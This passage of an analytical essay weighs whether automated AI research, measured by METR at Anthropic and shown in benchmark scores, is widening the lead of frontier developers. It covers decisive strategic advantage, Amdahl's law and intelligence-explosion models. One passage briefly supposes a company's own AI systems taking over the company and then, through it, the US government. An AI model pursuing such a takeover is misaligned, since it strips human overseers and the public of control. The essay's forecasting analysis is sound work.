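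A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a follower gains 100 ideas a year and is 100 ideas behind, it needs a year to reach the leader's present level. If progress then speeds up so that the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, even a lead twice as large, 200 ideas, amounts to only about ten weeks.

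He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for public discoveries. When most of the leader's progress comes from them, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

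Grace observed in 2014 that as long as most of an AI system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the system.

### How much progress must the leader make itself?

To put numbers on Kokotajlo's corrected argument, suppose that the follower gets 100 ideas a year, all public, and that the leader starts 100 ideas ahead, a one-year lag. Over the next five years, the flow of public ideas rises smoothly to 10 or 100 times its old rate. The leader gets all of these and also finds some that it keeps secret. The table shows its lead after five years and, in brackets, how long the follower would need to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

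| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds and keeps | Progress becomes 10 times faster | Progress becomes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ideas (5 weeks) | 100 ideas (4 days) |
| 10% | 320 ideas (4 months) | 1,290 ideas (7 weeks) |
| 30% | 940 ideas (11 months) | 4,710 ideas (6 months) |
| 50% | 2,050 ideas (25 months) | 10,850 ideas (13 months) |

Kokotajlo's threshold of 30 years at the old pace equals 3,000 ideas. To reach that in five years, the leader has to find about 60% of its new ideas itself if progress becomes 10 times faster, and about 21% if it becomes 100 times faster. Only at the slower speed would the leader have to find more ideas than everyone else makes public, so Kokotajlo's critics are right in that case. In his review, Kokotajlo guesses that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough, and 30% falls between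 the two results.

The example favours the leader because it assumes the follower keeps no ideas private. If the follower found and kept private as many ideas as the leader did, the lead would stay at 100 ideas whatever the speed. When Google DeepMind holds back papers for six months and its main rivals publish little, they all gain an advantage over outsiders but not necessarily over each other.

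One commenter on the review asked whether the lead in ideas might be what counts, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. His threshold already implies this, because the lead it requires gets shorter in time as progress speeds up, which amounts to requiring a fixed number of ideas. The correction still matters because a project that begins with a one-year lead has only a thirtieth of the lead it needs.

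In the same review, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano finds it plausible for a major country to pull far enough ahead of the others to win a war easily, but not for a company. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, perhaps after the company's own AI systems have taken over the company. This would require a smaller technological lead, though the arithmetic above is little help in estimating how much smaller.

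Whether a project can pull ahead by improving its own tools depends most on how much of the progress it uses is its own. This share is central to the disputes about both Engelbart and takeoff. Hanson's large community of toolmakers and Yudkowsky's company that makes 1% of the progress it uses are examples of the same obstacle, which is that most progress comes from outside the project. No AI developer publishes enough to show its share. The record of 2026 suggests that none was close to 60%, since first place on the general indices kept changing hands and several companies reached similar scores by their own efforts.

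AI systems that could do research by themselves might change this. A company could then run more researchers than the rest of the world employs, and its share of progress could rise from a few per cent to most of the total. It would still need chips to run these systems and test their ideas, and those chips would come from the same few factories that supply its rivals.

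## Is AI that does AI research widening the gap?

The main developers already use their own models for much of their research. This widens the gap between them only if the models speed up the leader's research, the gain isn't lost at another stage of the work, and rivals lack models that are equally good at research. If every developer's pace doubled, the leader's margin in points would stay the same and its lead in months would halve.

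### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed measure that rates research work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

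To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the rating, so Anthropic's model was judging its own contribution. The fixed cut-off may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude would have moved them all up to it.

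OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over that period.

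OpenAI's agents need a good deal of supervision. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that, in the same data, the agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that the longest tasks they could do alone 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that this had changed little by July. On METR's coding tasks, the equivalent figure for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was three hours.

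Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. His reading is good evidence that agents could not run a research programme alone in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about how much they speed up research, because an agent that needs one correction may still save a researcher most of a day.

### Has progress sped up?

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was that Anthropic's models' scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

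METR estimates that the pace of progress has risen to 1.9 times its old level, and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On these figures, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's overall estimate is close to a doubling, but the part it attributes to AI is somewhat smaller.

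Anthropic's own position changed quickly. In August it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In September it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing the model's tests), according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but it still did not conclude that AI had doubled its pace. On 9 November it gave the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, calling the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns one model and the second the company's research as a whole. But the second is partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement.

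Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It adds that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

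The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But experiments use compute too, and Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use was around five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who note that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

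Another problem is that progress sped up around October 2025, yet Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. Either AI that only assists researchers can greatly speed up progress, or something else caused the early part of the acceleration. METR believes AI's contribution grew over time, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Why staff feel faster than the company is

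In informal polling in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers such polls very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can exaggerate the benefit. In reporting on a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguishes between how much faster people work and how much more valuable their work becomes. A researcher who produces twelve charts in the time one used to take has not made twelve times as much progress, because people with a fast assistant may do extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

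Controlled experiments have the opposite problem. METR tried to measure the speed-up by having programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In a February update, METR (2026) explained that the experiment was missing the tasks where programmers expected AI to help most, and probably the most active AI users as well. The estimate was therefore likely too low.

Code output seems a more objective measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimates how much this would raise a researcher's total output if each line of new code were as useful as a line of the old. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time, and total output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power 0.5. Total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR gets a factor of more than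 2 from every standard formula it tried.

The most doubtful assumption is the one about useful code. AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and a researcher may keep code that nobody will run again. If progress also depends on compute, it would rise by less than researchers' output, even if that output did more than double.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If the part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

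overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up half the work tenfold, a 100-hour job takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the whole job is only 1.8 times as fast. The table shows the overall gain as AI speeds up a larger share of the work.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 10 times as fast | AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
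| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The law also shows how employees' estimates could be consistent with METR's. If AI makes staff 12 times as fast at work that takes up 45% of a project's time, the project goes 1.7 times as fast. The other 55% could be spent waiting for experiments to finish, for example.

As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, the time people needed to review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

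But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If coding was half the work and everything else took as long as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of finished work and, with it, the amount of code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means that its researchers changed what they do, that AI sped up other tasks too, or that much of the extra code was worth less. In the study of GitHub developers, releases rose far less than code, which is a reason to take the last possibility seriously.

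The bottom row of the table gives a reason to expect wider gaps later. If AI does its share of the work instantly, a developer that has automated 95% of its research works four times as fast as one that has automated 80%. The same difference of 15 percentage points matters much less early on, when a developer that has automated 35% of its research works only about 1.2 times as fast as one that has automated 20%.

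### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI can multiply the number of researchers much more easily than the number of chips. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

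The first specification uses each company's total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are substitutes. The second allows for the growing size of frontier models. A company with ten times the compute can run no more experiments at the scale of the best models if those models also take ten times the compute to train. Measured this way, the elasticity is about −0.1. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative here, so the result is best read as zero. That would mean extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

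The next table shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied the number of researchers and compute stayed the same. It uses the formula from the earlier example of developers A and B, with equal weight on researchers and compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
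| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (roughly their second estimate) | No change | No change |

Four companies over at most eleven years provide too little data to choose between these. Staff and compute also grew together at most of the companies, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The period ended before AI agents could do much research, so researchers had little reason to find ways of working with fewer experiments.

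OpenAI's experience in August suggests that compute was still scarce. When it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Those chips would have stood idle if a shortage of researchers or ideas had been the only constraint.

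METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Data may become a bottleneck in some fields before others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate many mathematics problems, check the answers and train on the correct ones, but this is much harder where answers can't easily be checked. A developer that pulled ahead through automated research would therefore probably do so first in mathematics and coding.

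### Could the process sustain itself?

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Whether this keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a model in which doubling the total research done so far makes software 2^m times as efficient. Doubling efficiency halves the compute needed for the same results, so a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

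To double efficiency again, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m), so each doubling takes 2^(1/m) times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now working on it. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/m) / 2

When m is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the previous one, and progress keeps accelerating. When m is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When m is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. The dividing line is at 1, as it is for Yudkowsky's k.

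In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought (2025) estimate that m starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. Allowing for this uncertainty and for limits on how far software can improve, they find about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

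Naam, by contrast, estimates from current data that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Neither side can measure the feedback directly, because nobody has yet fully automated AI research. METR's doubling does not settle whether the feedback can sustain itself, since feedback that soon dies out can also produce a single boost to speed.

The time each round of the loop takes may matter as much as the loop's strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless this generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If each new model needs a training run of at least two months, there can be at most six generations a year, however good the research between runs is, though six could still bring enormous progress.

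A shortage of compute could also stop the process sooner. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the developer's training compute. Automated researchers would reach that limit and then have to wait for more chips.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others, in which AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. The difference matters for who leads, because a developer can keep better software secret and use it immediately, while better chips take much longer and would probably come from factories that also supply its rivals.

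### Do rivals have the same research tools?

Unlike Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, AI developers sell many of their best tools, even to rivals such as SpaceX. OpenAI and Google also have strong models of their own. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Public access probably helps smaller developers most, because they could not build such tools themselves.

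METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October and were better than anything then available to the public. Anthropic's staff could use them, but rivals' staff could not. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay lost Anthropic sales and public standing, but it may have helped Anthropic's research relative to rivals if its researchers used Mythos during those months.

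The value of such a head start depends on how much better the new model is at research. In the invented example below, the leader uses each new model for four months before its rivals have one as good.

| Speed of research with the old model | Speed with the new model | Lead gained in four months, at the new speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2 weeks |
| 1.7 times | 2 times | 2 to 3 weeks |
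| 5 times | 10 times | 2 months |

A few weeks is small compared with the differences caused by the timing of training runs, although each new model could add to the lead. Two months would be substantial, since Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Knowing how to use the models may be a more lasting advantage than the models themselves. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence from METR's report partly by arguing that the evidence could give others a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He evidently believes that rivals could speed up if they knew what Anthropic was doing. If he is right, the advantage is real, but Anthropic would lose it if a few well-informed employees moved to rivals.

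Since November, Anthropic has also limited its own head start by waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, with an exception for safety work. In the middle row of the table, the wait would set it back by about two days of progress. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would use up much of a four-month head start.

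### What a widening gap would look like

If automated research were widening the gap, the frontrunner should stay in front longer and followers should take longer to catch up. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026. The leader on the general indices still changed every few weeks or months, and the average lag of open-weight models had grown only from three months to four.

Human votes on Arena showed a similar pattern in March 2026. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, while the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%, according to Stanford HAI (2026). We would expect this if the richest developers all had good research tools and the rest did not. But differences in compute could also explain it, and the gap had been unusually small in 2024.

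If only one company doubled its pace of improvement, the gap should be clear within six months. Suppose two developers are level and both improving by 14 ECI points a year when one of them doubles its pace. It will be 3.5 points ahead after three months, 7 after six months and 14 after a year. A single ECI score is uncertain by about three points.

The public scores show no such gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic's new model scored 155.3 and OpenAI's scored 155.9. By late October each company's best model scored 169, so Anthropic had gained 13.7 points and OpenAI 13.1. OpenAI may have sped up by about as much as Anthropic, or Anthropic's acceleration may have been mostly in models it had not released. Anthropic may also have been improving more slowly than OpenAI before October 2025, so that doubling its pace only brought it level.

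The public scores also don't show the rate of improvement doubling across the industry. The best score rose by 19 points in the 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 18 points a year. That is faster than the recent trend of 14 points a year but well short of the 28 that would be double. thezvi notes that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included.

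Safety delays make the public record harder to interpret. By late October Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining its next model, and a month later it said the start had moved by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also held back general releases of new frontier models while it improved its detection of misuse. If Anthropic loses first place in early 2027, the cause could be the delay rather than slower research. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot confirm either the original date or the new one.

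Assessments like METR's at OpenAI and Google would help most, because they could show whether the gap between the companies' unreleased models is growing. The evidence now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose, a problem raised in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. In late November, OpenAI published how much better its models had become at predicting text during pretraining, and it asked other developers to do the same (thezvi, in *AI #196*). Such figures would be directly comparable between companies only if they all tested on the same text. But even on different texts, each company's figures would help show whether its own pretraining was speeding up.
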